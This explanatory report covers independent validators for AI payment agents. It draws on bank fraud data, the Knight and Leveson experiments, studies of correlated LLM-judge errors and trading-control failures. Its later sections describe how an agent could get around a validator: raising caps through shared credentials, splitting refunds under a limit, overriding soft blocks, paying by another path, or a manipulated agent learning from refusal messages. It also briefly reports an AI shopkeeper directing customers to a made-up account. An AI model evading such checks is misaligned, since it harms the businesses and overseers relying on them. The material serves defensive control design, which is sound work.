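Banks have far more experience with validators than anyone has with payment agents. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, estimates that the industry stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 criminals tried to steal. Criminals stole the other £703 million.

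That is a miss rate of about 30% by value, six times the 5% in the refund example and three times the 10% that the British fuel storage guidance implies for an ordinary layer of protection. The rate varies by payment type. Banks stopped 96% of attempted cheque fraud, but only about 70% of attempted fraud on cards and through remote banking.

The 70p figure covers only unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment. Losses from authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, rose by 19% in 2025 to £576 million. UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, so some of these scams began in earlier years.

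European figures suggest that the usual checks protect people poorly once a criminal has deceived them. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (European Banking Authority and European Central Bank, 2025) attributes more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 to manipulation of the payer. Card payments with strong authentication, such as a password plus confirmation on a phone, had lower fraud rates than those without it. Credit transfers with strong authentication had higher fraud rates, probably because banks use it on riskier payments. A deceived customer will usually pass authentication anyway, because they are the real customer. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers, compared with 38% for cards. In France, manipulation fraud rose by 37% to €245 million in the first half of 2025 (Banque de France, 2026).

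Banks can improve these checks if they have a reason to. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examined authorised fraud in Britain before and after the reimbursement rule of October 2024. The monthly value of scams on the main instant payment system was about 21% lower afterwards than in 2023. This fall is compatible with the rise UK Finance reported, because Frontier Economics dated each scam by when it happened and left out those that victims took more than six months to report. The study could not separate the rule's effect from other changes. But losses fell most at the firms that previously had the worst fraud rates, and several firms told the evaluators that the prospect of paying victims had prompted them to invest. A payment gateway that loses nothing on a bad refund has less reason to improve its checks.

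### What payee-name checks have achieved

The large fraud reductions claimed for payee-name checks are hard to interpret because sources apply the same figure to different kinds of fraud. Finextra's *What Australia's Confirmation of Payee means for the future of fraud prevention* reports that impersonation fraud in the Netherlands fell by 81% after the country introduced such a check. *Confirmation of Payee* (Bish and Nounou, 2024) gives the same figure for fraud in "foreign domestic transfers".

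The British claims are no better supported. Bish and Nounou credit the check with promising results and cite a 17% fall in authorised fraud in 2023, but UK Finance reported that losses fell by about 5% that year and the number of cases rose by 12%. *Confirmation of Payee reaches two billion checks* (2024), from the operator of Britain's retail payment systems, reports a fall of only 1% in the first half of 2023. Finextra's article also says investment scams have fallen by 30% since Britain introduced the check in 2020, but UK Finance recorded losses from those scams of £109 million in 2020 and £222 million in 2025.

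Neither these comparisons nor Frontier Economics separates the effect of the name check from that of other changes. Frontier Economics thinks much of the check's effect probably came before 2023, because the largest banks, which handle around 90% of the relevant payments, had used it since 2020.

The breakdown by type of scam is more useful than the overall percentages. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real supplier or solicitor, but a criminal has substituted a different account. Losses from these fell to about £139 million in 2025, and most types were at their lowest since 2020. In others, the victim pays the intended person, who then never delivers the goods or the investment. Those losses rose by 35% to £437 million. Name checks can't detect this second kind of scam because the name on the account is correct. UK Finance says that name checks may help to catch substituted accounts,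 but that people who believe in an investment tend to pay despite warnings.

The same division appears in APort Vault, where the engine stopped payments to the wrong recipient but could not check whether a payment to the right recipient was deserved.

Name checks also give an idea of how many honest payments strict enforcement would block. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that French checks produced a full or partial match for 80% of about 180 million transactions in their first compulsory month. Fraud makes up only about 0.001% of the value of European credit transfers, so almost all of the roughly 36 million transactions without a match must have been honest. A company whose policy engine blocked every mismatch would hold up payments to many genuine suppliers for each fraudster it caught, at least until it had corrected the names in its files.

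Customers seem to find the warnings useful. In a survey for Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, half of the people who had noticed the check said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers. The survey recorded people's recollections, not a measured reduction in fraud, and the incorrect transfers include simple typing mistakes.

### Why these rates do not carry over to an agent's errors

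The 70% figure does not cover authorised fraud, the closest human equivalent to an accounts-payable agent misreading an invoice. Much of a bank's fraud detection is designed to catch impostors, and the agent is not an impostor. The figure therefore doesn't support a company's claim that its bank will stop 70% of its agent's bad payments.

Some of the banks' defences also need a human payer. Frontier Economics found that specialist teams often had to speak to customers to make them reconsider a payment. When an agent makes the payment, this works only if the bank knows which employee to call and that employee knows enough about the invoice to say whether it is genuine.

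Other differences could make a validator perform better on an agent's errors than on fraud. Criminals adapt to the checks they meet. The average loss per case of British card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025 as criminals moved to smaller and more numerous thefts. An agent that makes a mistake is not trying to stay under a limit, so a cap may catch a larger share of its large errors than of a thief's requests. This advantage disappears if a criminal is manipulating the agent.

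A bank's figures for customers who saw a name-mismatch warning and could still pay would also understate the protection a company gets if its policy engine blocks every mismatch.

Finally, the 70% is a share of the money, not of the number of payments. A bank that stops one fraud of £7,000 and misses thirty of £100 has stopped 70% of the value but only one attempt in 31. The refund agent's requests average $40, and its risk comes largely from small payments that look normal, so a rate dominated by a few large thefts could be badly wrong for it.

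## When does the validator depend on the agent's information or reasoning?

The policy engine in APort Vault compared each recipient with its own list. Suppose it had instead relied on a "recipient verified" field that the agent filled in. An agent that accepted an attacker's forged record of a passed check would probably have marked the recipient as verified, and the engine would have let the payment through.

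A validator can run on separate software from a separate company and still make the same mistakes as the agent. It may rely on information from the agent, or from a source that also misled the agent. It may also judge requests much as the agent does. Either kind of dependence raises b, the share of bad requests whose cause also makes the validator fail.

### Fields that the gateway takes on trust

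A refund request combines facts that the gateway already has with claims that it cannot test.

| Item | Where the gateway gets it | What happens if the agent gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original card | Its own record of the sale | The gateway refuses any other card |
| Original charge, less earlier refunds | Its own record of the sale | The gateway refuses any larger refund |
| Amount to refund | The agent | The gateway pays if enough of the charge is left |
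| Charge identifier | The agent | The gateway checks the request against the wrong sale |
| Reason for the refund | The agent | The gateway stores the reason and pays |
| "Delivery checked" flag, if the retailer adds one | The agent | The gateway pays |

The charge identifier is an easily overlooked input from the agent. Suppose a customer returns a $25 scarf, but the agent enters the identifier of a $180 coat that the same customer bought a month earlier and kept. A $180 refund matches a real charge, goes to the right card and is below the $200 cap. The gateway's record is independent of the agent, but the agent chose which charge the refund was checked against.

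The gateway's record may also be too coarse to catch a wrong refund amount. If a customer bought a $40 shirt and $60 shoes in one order, the gateway has only a single charge of $100, so it will pay $60 for the return of the shirt if the agent requests that amount.

A false refund reason does little harm if no decision depends on it. But suppose the retailer has a rule such as "refund without a return if the parcel was lost". If the agent fills in "lost", the rule only checks what the agent entered. The engine could look up the parcel with the carrier instead, but it must also take the tracking number from the order. If the agent supplies the number, it may give the one for a different parcel that really is missing.

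The agent's claims can also reach the validator indirectly, through the customer records that the refund agent updates. If the agent notes that a delivery problem is "confirmed" and the policy engine later reads that note, the engine is relying on the agent's own opinion, even though the note is stored in the retailer's database. To tell whether a field is independent of the agent, the retailer has to know who can write to it as well as where it is stored.

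### What a valid signature leaves unprotected

Aviv and colleagues conclude from their analysis of AP2 that a valid signature does not show that a payment matches the user's intent. Signatures protect the purchase data after signing, but the signed mandates do not cover the product listings, tool results and messages that shaped the purchase beforehand. Someone who manipulates that material can cause a mandate to be correctly signed for something the user never wanted.

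AP2's later checks may all pass in such a case. Matching hashes show that nobody has swapped the merchant's checkout record, but they would also match if the record had listed the wrong product from the start.

One security requirement in the analysis is that each verifier performs its own checks instead of relying on another party's assertion. This guards against a careless or dishonest verifier, but it cannot correct a mistake in what the user signed. Aviv and colleagues say that for purchases made in the user's absence, verifiers must enforce the constraints in the open mandate, but nothing guarantees that those constraints express what the user meant. Suppose a misleading product page convinces the agent that the wrong charger fits the user's laptop. The agent drafts an open mandate for that model, and the user approves it without noticing the mistake. Every verifier will then enforce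 a mandate for the wrong charger.

A shared source of information makes this worse. Agents often get outside data through a tool server, a program that answers requests for things like prices and stock levels. Aviv and colleagues compare several ways to set up AP2. In one, the shopping agent and the merchant's agent have separate servers, with no common storage or credentials. In another, both use the same server, so compromising it can influence both sides of the purchase. The merchant's agent might otherwise have contradicted a false price, but with a shared server it receives the same false price as the shopping agent. An online marketplace can hide a similar dependence, because the user's agent deals with one visible merchant while unseen sellers supply the item, the price and the facts in any later dispute.

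The retailer could have this problem without any attacker. If the refund agent and the policy engine both get tracking data through one server, and the server returns yesterday's data, both will treat a parcel delivered this morning as missing. A direct connection from the engine to the carrier would remove that fault, but errors in the carrier's own data would still affect both systems.

### Bybit: several approvers and one screen

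People who approve payments can also share a source of information. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit during what looked like a routine transfer between two of its own wallets. Bybit (2025) said that day that the attack had altered the transaction and masked the interface on which its staff approved it. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

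The wallet that thieves emptied in the Bybit hack required at least three approvals for each transfer, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). But the approvers all relied on one web interface from an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. Bybit's co-founder, Ben Zhou, wrote that they had all seen a masked screen showing the correct address, according to Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025).

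A week later, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published the supplier's preliminary finding that the attackers had worked through a Safe{Wallet} developer's compromised computer. Outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the smart contracts, the programs that hold the funds and count the signatures. The control therefore worked as designed, and authorised people gave the genuine approvals it required. But they had all relied on the same false information, so their approvals provided little more assurance than a single approval.

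The approvers had another source of information, since the wallet software or device that produces a signature can also display what it is about to sign. But an independent source gives little protection if its user cannot understand it. Rivas and colleagues found that the important part of this transaction was not in a form people can read, and that the false version was easy to mistake for a normal one. They conclude that the approvers trusted the web interface and signed without checking the contents carefully. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reported that Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, had raised that possibility when the supplier's findings came out.

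Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service checking each transaction against fixed policies might have prevented the theft. The service would have read the transaction itself rather than what appeared on the screen.

Suppose a retailer requires a supervisor to approve every refund above $100, and the supervisor sees a summary written by the AI agent. If the agent bases the summary on a false story, the summary will make the story sound reasonable. A second supervisor who reads the same summary adds little protection, but one who sees the order and the carrier's tracking page is much more likely to notice that something is wrong.

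### The 27 programs of Knight and Leveson

Two systems can also make the same mistakes because they solve a problem in the same way, even if they never communicate. The classic evidence is from software engineering, where some designers of critical systems had several teams write the same program separately. They hoped the versions would fail on different inputs, so that a majority vote would mask any one version's errors. The vote would be as reliable as they had calculated only if the failures were statistically independent.

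*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

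Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. At the 99% confidence level, Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

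About half of the faults involved more than one program. Separating the teams had not prevented this, since in a preliminary analysis every common fault appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson did not attribute the common faults to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that capable people make mistakes in the same places.

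Critics at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that a stricter development process would have given a different result. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion with programs written by a method close to the critics' own. They added that different faults can cause failures on the same input. Many of the faults behind the joint failures in their experiment looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Different code therefore does not establish that a company's agent and validator are independent.

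Knight and Leveson's data show that diversity helps, and they had never claimed otherwise. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. Given the individual failure rates, the vote would have failed on only about one if the programs had failed independently. Diversity cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17, whereas independent failures would have cut it by a factor of more than 600. Setting a risk tier by assuming independence would have been badly wrong, and so would giving the extra programs no credit.

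A payment validator works more like another system that Knight and Leveson mention than like a vote. In that system, Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. The protection fails only if both programs are wrong on the same case, so it depends on the number of joint failures.

### Programs written by AI

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers, using the original specification, five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

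Using a different company's tool did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen conditions in the specification. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

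Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. The trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting removed errors that only one program made, including those of a program that failed more than 10,000 times, but it did almost nothing about the shared mistake.

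This evidence comes from one problem in the 1980s, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found much the same with twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain expected if their failures were independent, and voting among five achieved 44%. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. A company that uses the same model as agent and validator, changing only the instructions, should therefore expect the two to share many of their errors.

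### A second language model as validator

Most payment validators are fixed-rule software, but a company may add a second language model to judge whether a customer's story is believable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company made the same mistake more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

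The retailer cannot use the 60% as its value for b, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not measure how often a second model would miss the first one's mistakes. Another test by Kim and colleagues, in which one model graded the answers of others, is more relevant to the retailer. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrated weaker models. It underrated better models because it marked correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. If the retailer uses a cheap model to review a stronger agent, the reviewer may refuse refunds that the agent was right to approve.

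*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. A more capable model may still be worth using. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upgrade cuts the agent's bad requests from 1,000 a year to 200, while the share the reviewer wrongly approves rises from 20% to 40%. The number wrongly approved each year still falls from 200 to 80.

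Adding more reviewers brings little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is the source of the estimate that nine judges from seven model families carry about two independent votes. The calculation is:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with r = 0.391, the result is 2.18. With five judges it is already nearly 2, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so a company should not treat unanimous approval as nearly certain to be correct.

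The judges in that study had to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be items on which people reasonably differ. The panel also included older models, such as GPT-4o. However, Kohli found a similar number of effective votes when the judges instead chose the better of two responses.

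A reviewer from a different model family seems to be a better choice than one from the agent's own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models as both problem solvers and checkers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by a model from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

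Evidence also suggests that the latest models each have characteristic errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined cases in which leading models misjudged whether an agent had met a list of requirements. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict.

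This is compatible with correlated errors, since two models can differ in strictness and still misjudge many of the same cases. But the choice of reviewer matters, as the gap between the two judges in APort Vault also suggested. In the 2026 inspection, one common error was accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, which is especially relevant to refunds. A reviewer that makes this error might approve a claim because it includes a tracking number, without checking whether the parcel arrived.

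### Two tests for the retailer

To find which inputs reach the validator without passing through the agent, the retailer can list every field that affects the validator's decision and trace each one to the person or system that first wrote it. The list should include fields the agent selects, such as the charge identifier, and records the agent can edit.

Staff can check the list with an experiment. They keep the order, the tracking data and the amount the same, and change only how persuasively the agent explains the refund. If the decision changes, the validator depends on the agent's explanation. They then keep the explanation the same and change the carrier's record from "lost" to "delivered". If the decision does not change, the validator is not using the carrier's record, even if the design documents list it as an input. The gateway will pass the persuasion test and fail the tracking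 test, because it uses neither the explanation nor the tracking data. That result would be acceptable for a validator presented only as a way to enforce amounts and cards.

**Does the validator still refuse when the agent's account is false but plausible?** Obvious lies make this test too easy. The agent's account should be consistent, use the right amount and leave out the one fact that would change the decision. For example, the agent might correctly report that the customer complained twice and that the parcel was three days late, but not that someone signed for it.

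Omissions like this are hard for AI reviewers to detect. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), missing premises were harder for models to spot in flawed reasoning than contradictions or invented facts. The models caught 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, wrongly flagging 20% of sound reasoning in both cases. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the retailer would hold up 19,800 of its 99,000 good refunds each year. Giving the reviewer the tracking record would probably work better than relying on it to infer what the agent left out.

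Comparing how often the reviewer misses the agent's real mistakes and invented ones gives a rough estimate of b. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates against known correct answers, separately for each pair of model and judge. Suppose the reviewer misses 20 of 200 bad requests that staff invented (10%) and 80 of 200 that the agent produced by mistake (40%). If shared judgement explains the whole difference, b is about 33%, but part of the difference may be because the staff's examples were easier to spot.

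A few hundred cases are enough to tell a b of 5% from one of 33%, but not for a company that needs almost perfect protection, such as a bank whose agent sends very large transfers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at extremely low failure rates no practical experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently, and that the arguments for simply assuming independence are too weak. Such a bank could not show independence by testing, so it would have to limit how much a joint failure could cost.

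## Who can change, override or go around the validator?

Even a validator with its own data and judgement gives little protection if the agent, or someone on the agent's side, controls it. The retailer's $200 cap needs no information from the agent, but if the agent's credential also gives access to the policy engine's settings, the agent can raise the cap to $2,000 and then request a larger refund. The retailer's fourth premise, that the agent cannot alter or avoid the validator, can fail in four ways.

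| Route | Access that makes it possible | Design that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the rules | Write access to the caps, the approved lists or the validator's code | A separate credential and a separate owner for the settings |
| Overriding a refusal | Permission to dismiss a warning, or to split a request and send it again | Refusals that the requester cannot lift, and limits on totals |
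| Paying by another path | A second tool, account or credential that can move money | One payment path, with the check at its last point |
| Switching the validator off, or waiting for it to fail | Permission to stop it, or software that treats no answer as approval | Refusal on failure, and an alarm when the checks stop |

None of these needs an attacker. In several of the cases below, people were only trying to get their work done.

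### Changing the rules

American stockbrokers faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. A broker that belongs to an exchange often lets customers, such as trading firms, send orders under the broker's identifier. The broker is legally responsible for those orders, but some used to reach the exchange without any check, an arrangement known as "naked" access. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended it with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and to keep the checks under their "direct and exclusive control".

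The SEC explained why in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, places $720 million of orders in two minutes, so a check that runs afterwards comes too late. And a customer who controlled the checks on its own orders "would be policing itself", while the broker took the immediate financial risk.

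Exclusive control depends mainly on who can adjust the limits. A broker may buy its checking software from a company that is independent of the customer, but only the broker's staff may change the customer's credit limit during the day. Under the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), independence depends on the substance of the relationship. A supplier with no ownership ties to the customer may still not qualify if the two have a business relationship that could interfere with the controls.

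The SEC's one exception lets a broker hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the person behind the orders better. The broker that provides access always keeps control of the financial limits. The retailer could divide the work in the same way. The team that runs the agent may know best which reasons for a refund are plausible, so it could check those, but someone else should set the caps.

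Wedbush Securities is the clearest case under the exclusive-control clause. The Los Angeles broker had about 50 such customers, who together traded some 30 billion shares a month. The SEC (2014) alleged that 80% of these customers used trading platforms that they owned or leased themselves, where they could set, change or disable the risk controls. One customer repeatedly switched off a setting meant to stop it from trading with itself. Many of the platform providers had told Wedbush by email that it had exclusive control of the settings, but Wedbush had no contract with them and kept no record of the settings that would have revealed a change. Two executives responsible for the controls also received bonuses tied to their division's profits, which depended largely on how much these customers traded. ThinkAdvisor (2014) reported that Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and paid a $2.44 million penalty.

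A retailer that rents its gateway from a payment company could end up in much the same position, because anyone with the administrator's login can edit the gateway's rules. If the team that built the agent has that login, and the team's manager is judged on how fast customers get refunds, the gateway is independent only in the sense that an outside firm owns it.

The agent may also be able to change the cap without using the settings page, by editing the file that stores the policy engine's rules or by creating new credentials. The retailer therefore needs to know who can edit the cap and who can grant that permission. It is safer if the finance team controls the settings, a second person approves each change, and the log of changes is kept where neither the agent nor its developers can alter it.

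Authorised changes can do harm too. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, advises firms to document why they adjust a limit and to make sure temporary adjustments revert. Its examiners also found that some firms let a trading venue set their limits.

Citigroup's London trading business made a change of this kind in March 2020. One of its controls suspended an order if the share price had moved by 5% since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after a huge mistaken trade in May 2022, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The old threshold would have suspended more of that trade. An expiry date on the change would have restored the 5% threshold automatically.

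### Overriding a refusal

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The order system's hard blocks cancelled an order and the trader could not lift them, while its soft blocks only displayed a warning that the trader could dismiss. The system listed 711 warnings in one window, which showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's other main financial regulator. The trader dismissed all the soft-block warnings at once without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a second window that showed a remaining total of about $196 billion.

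| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected part on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspended part after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

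The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after placing it. Several European share indices had dropped briefly in the meantime. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

More than 99% of the mistaken basket, by value, was never sold, partly because the algorithm was spreading the sale over the whole day. Citigroup still sold 24 times what the trader had intended. When an error is this large, a control can have a very high catch rate and still allow a serious loss.

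The main hard limit was $2 billion per stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could in principle have reached almost $700 billion without triggering it. London had no hard limit on the basket's total. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the FCA found that a limit of this kind would have cancelled the whole basket. Since $4 billion is nearly 70 times the intended trade, the limit could have stopped this error without disrupting ordinary business.

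In a payment system, an agent may be able to override a soft block just by setting a field in its request that means "proceed anyway". An agent that receives a warning may use this field if its instructions emphasise finishing the task. The retailer should leave the field out and send refused requests to someone who is not accountable for how fast the agent works.

Someone also has to review people's overrides. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a broker with no system for recording and reviewing its traders' overrides of soft blocks. The broker's predecessor had told four regulatory bodies in September 2023 that it had fixed or was fixing the problem, but it had not done so. The resulting fines totaled $225,000, which is probably too small to deter a large firm.

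People can also get past a hard limit by splitting a request. In May 2018, an exchange refused a Citigroup order for about 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order. Staff split it into two orders, each under the limit. The first bought 2 million shares, but nobody noticed until too late that the exchange had also refused the matching sell order, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Splitting orders was the normal way to comply with the limit, so the staff were not evading it.

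An agent that has to refund $350 under a $200 cap might similarly try two refunds of $175, without intending to deceive anyone. The policy engine can prevent this by also keeping a running total for each order. Sometimes the larger refund will be correct and the cap too low for that case. SEC staff let a broker raise a limit that a customer has already hit, but the broker must consider whether the change is appropriate and record its reasons.

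### Paying by another path

Knight Capital, an American broker, had checks against mistaken orders when it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, but they came before the point where the error occurred. Customers' orders passed through several systems with checks and then reached a router, which divided them into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers, and an obsolete function there kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight had no adequate check between the router and the market, not even one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

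Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Staff watched the positions on a screen that did not show the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about a related error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The violations did not include a breach of the exclusive-control clause. Knight controlled its own checks, but the faulty orders were generated after those checks had run.

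A payment system can fail in the same way. Suppose the policy engine approves a supplier payment of $50,000 and passes it to a queue, which sends the payment again whenever the bank is slow to reply. The supplier is then paid several times on one approval. The gateway would refuse repeated refunds once they used up the original charge, but supplier invoices have no such check. The last system before the bank has to recognise a repeated request, usually by a unique number attached to each payment.

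In the Citigroup error, a check covered one order path but not the other. The desk could send orders directly to the market or through the trading algorithms. On the direct path, a hard block cancelled any order above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume. The algorithm path had no such block, although the FCA found that one would have cancelled every order in the mistaken basket. Asking only whether the firm had a hard limit on volume might therefore not have revealed the gap.

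An agent's other ways around the validator may not look like payments. The refund agent might be able to issue store credit, create discount codes, or change a customer's bank details so that staff send a later payment to the wrong account. It might also ask a second agent, which has a stronger credential, to make the payment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore recommends that an agent's profile record what other agents may do on its behalf.

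Two cases from 2025 show how AI agents can lose money when a payment check is missing or covers the wrong payments. In March, an intruder got into the control dashboard of AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency and had its own wallet, and queued instructions that made it send about 55 ether, worth a little over $100,000. Its operator's public account mentioned no separate check on the recipient or the amount. A cap on transfers that could not be changed from the dashboard would have limited the loss.

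The other agent was Claude, which Anthropic let run a small shop in its office. Claude sold goods below cost, gave discounts too freely and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A gateway on outgoing payments would not have stopped any of this, because the shop lost money through its prices and incoming payments.

The surest way to prevent payments that bypass the validator is to give the validator the only payment credential, so that the agent must submit every payment request to it. The retailer can check this daily by comparing the money that left its account with the total that the validator approved. An unexplained difference means that money is leaving without going through the validator. Store credit and discount codes need a similar but separate comparison because they do not appear in the bank account.

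### When the validator fails or someone switches it off

OWASP's scoring system gives full credit only to a mitigation that fails closed, and Citigroup's trade suggests why. Before sending the basket, the trader checked its size in a field that was meant to show the number of units multiplied by the index price. But the price feed was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. With a working feed, it would have shown about $444 billion.

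The soft block on the basket's total had the same problem. It reported that it could not calculate the value because market data was missing, and the trader could dismiss that message along with the others. A system that fails closed would have rejected any basket it could not price.

Thieves sabotaged the payment checks at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, in February 2016. On a Thursday night, at the start of the Bangladeshi weekend, they used the bank's own terminals to send payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the bank kept an account. The orders went through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and the US Justice Department describes them as "fraudulently authenticated". According to SecurityWeek, their malware altered the bank's messaging software so that its validity checks always reported success. The thieves also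 deleted records of the transfers, so the bank could trust neither its checks nor its records.

The checks that worked were in New York, out of the thieves' reach. Fortune (2016) reported that the New York Fed first rejected all 35 requests because they lacked the names of intermediary banks. The thieves corrected the format and sent them again. This time the Fed refused 30 and approved five, worth $101 million. One $20 million transfer was later reversed because of a misspelling, which left the thieves with $81 million. BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* puts the total attempted theft at $951 million, so the Fed refused about 89% of it by value.

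This is good evidence for putting a validator under someone else's control, but the validator was far from perfect. The five approved requests had been among the 35 that the Fed refused earlier the same day. The first refusal apparently delayed the thieves only as long as it took to fix the format. A payment system could treat a burst of refusals as a warning and suspend the account until someone has spoken to its owner. The retailer could do the same if its agent had, say, ten requests refused in an hour. It should also consider how much detail to put in refusal messages, because an explanation that helps an agent correct an innocent mistake also helps a manipulated agent get a fraudulent request approved.

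If the retailer's validator failed closed, an hour's outage would delay only about 11 refunds at the agent's usual pace. A company that has to pay wages by a deadline will be more tempted to build an emergency bypass. If it does, the bypass needs its own cap, an owner outside the agent's team and a set time when it closes automatically.

If someone disables one rule and forgets to turn it back on, the mistake is harder to notice than an outage because payments continue as normal and nobody complains. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats an institution's claim about its controls as failed if a documented control is missing from the running configuration. The retailer can check for a missing rule automatically by sending the policy engine a request for a $201 refund every hour from a test account. If the engine accepts one, an alarm should sound and the agent should stop.

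### People who approve payments

Many companies send large or unusual payments to a person for approval. That person is also a validator, and their miss rate depends on the workload and on how often something is wrong. Suppose a supervisor at the retailer reviews 5,000 refunds a year, or about 20 each working day, and 50 of them are bad, or about one a week. A supervisor who approved every refund unread would be right 99% of the time and would get very little feedback about the bad ones.

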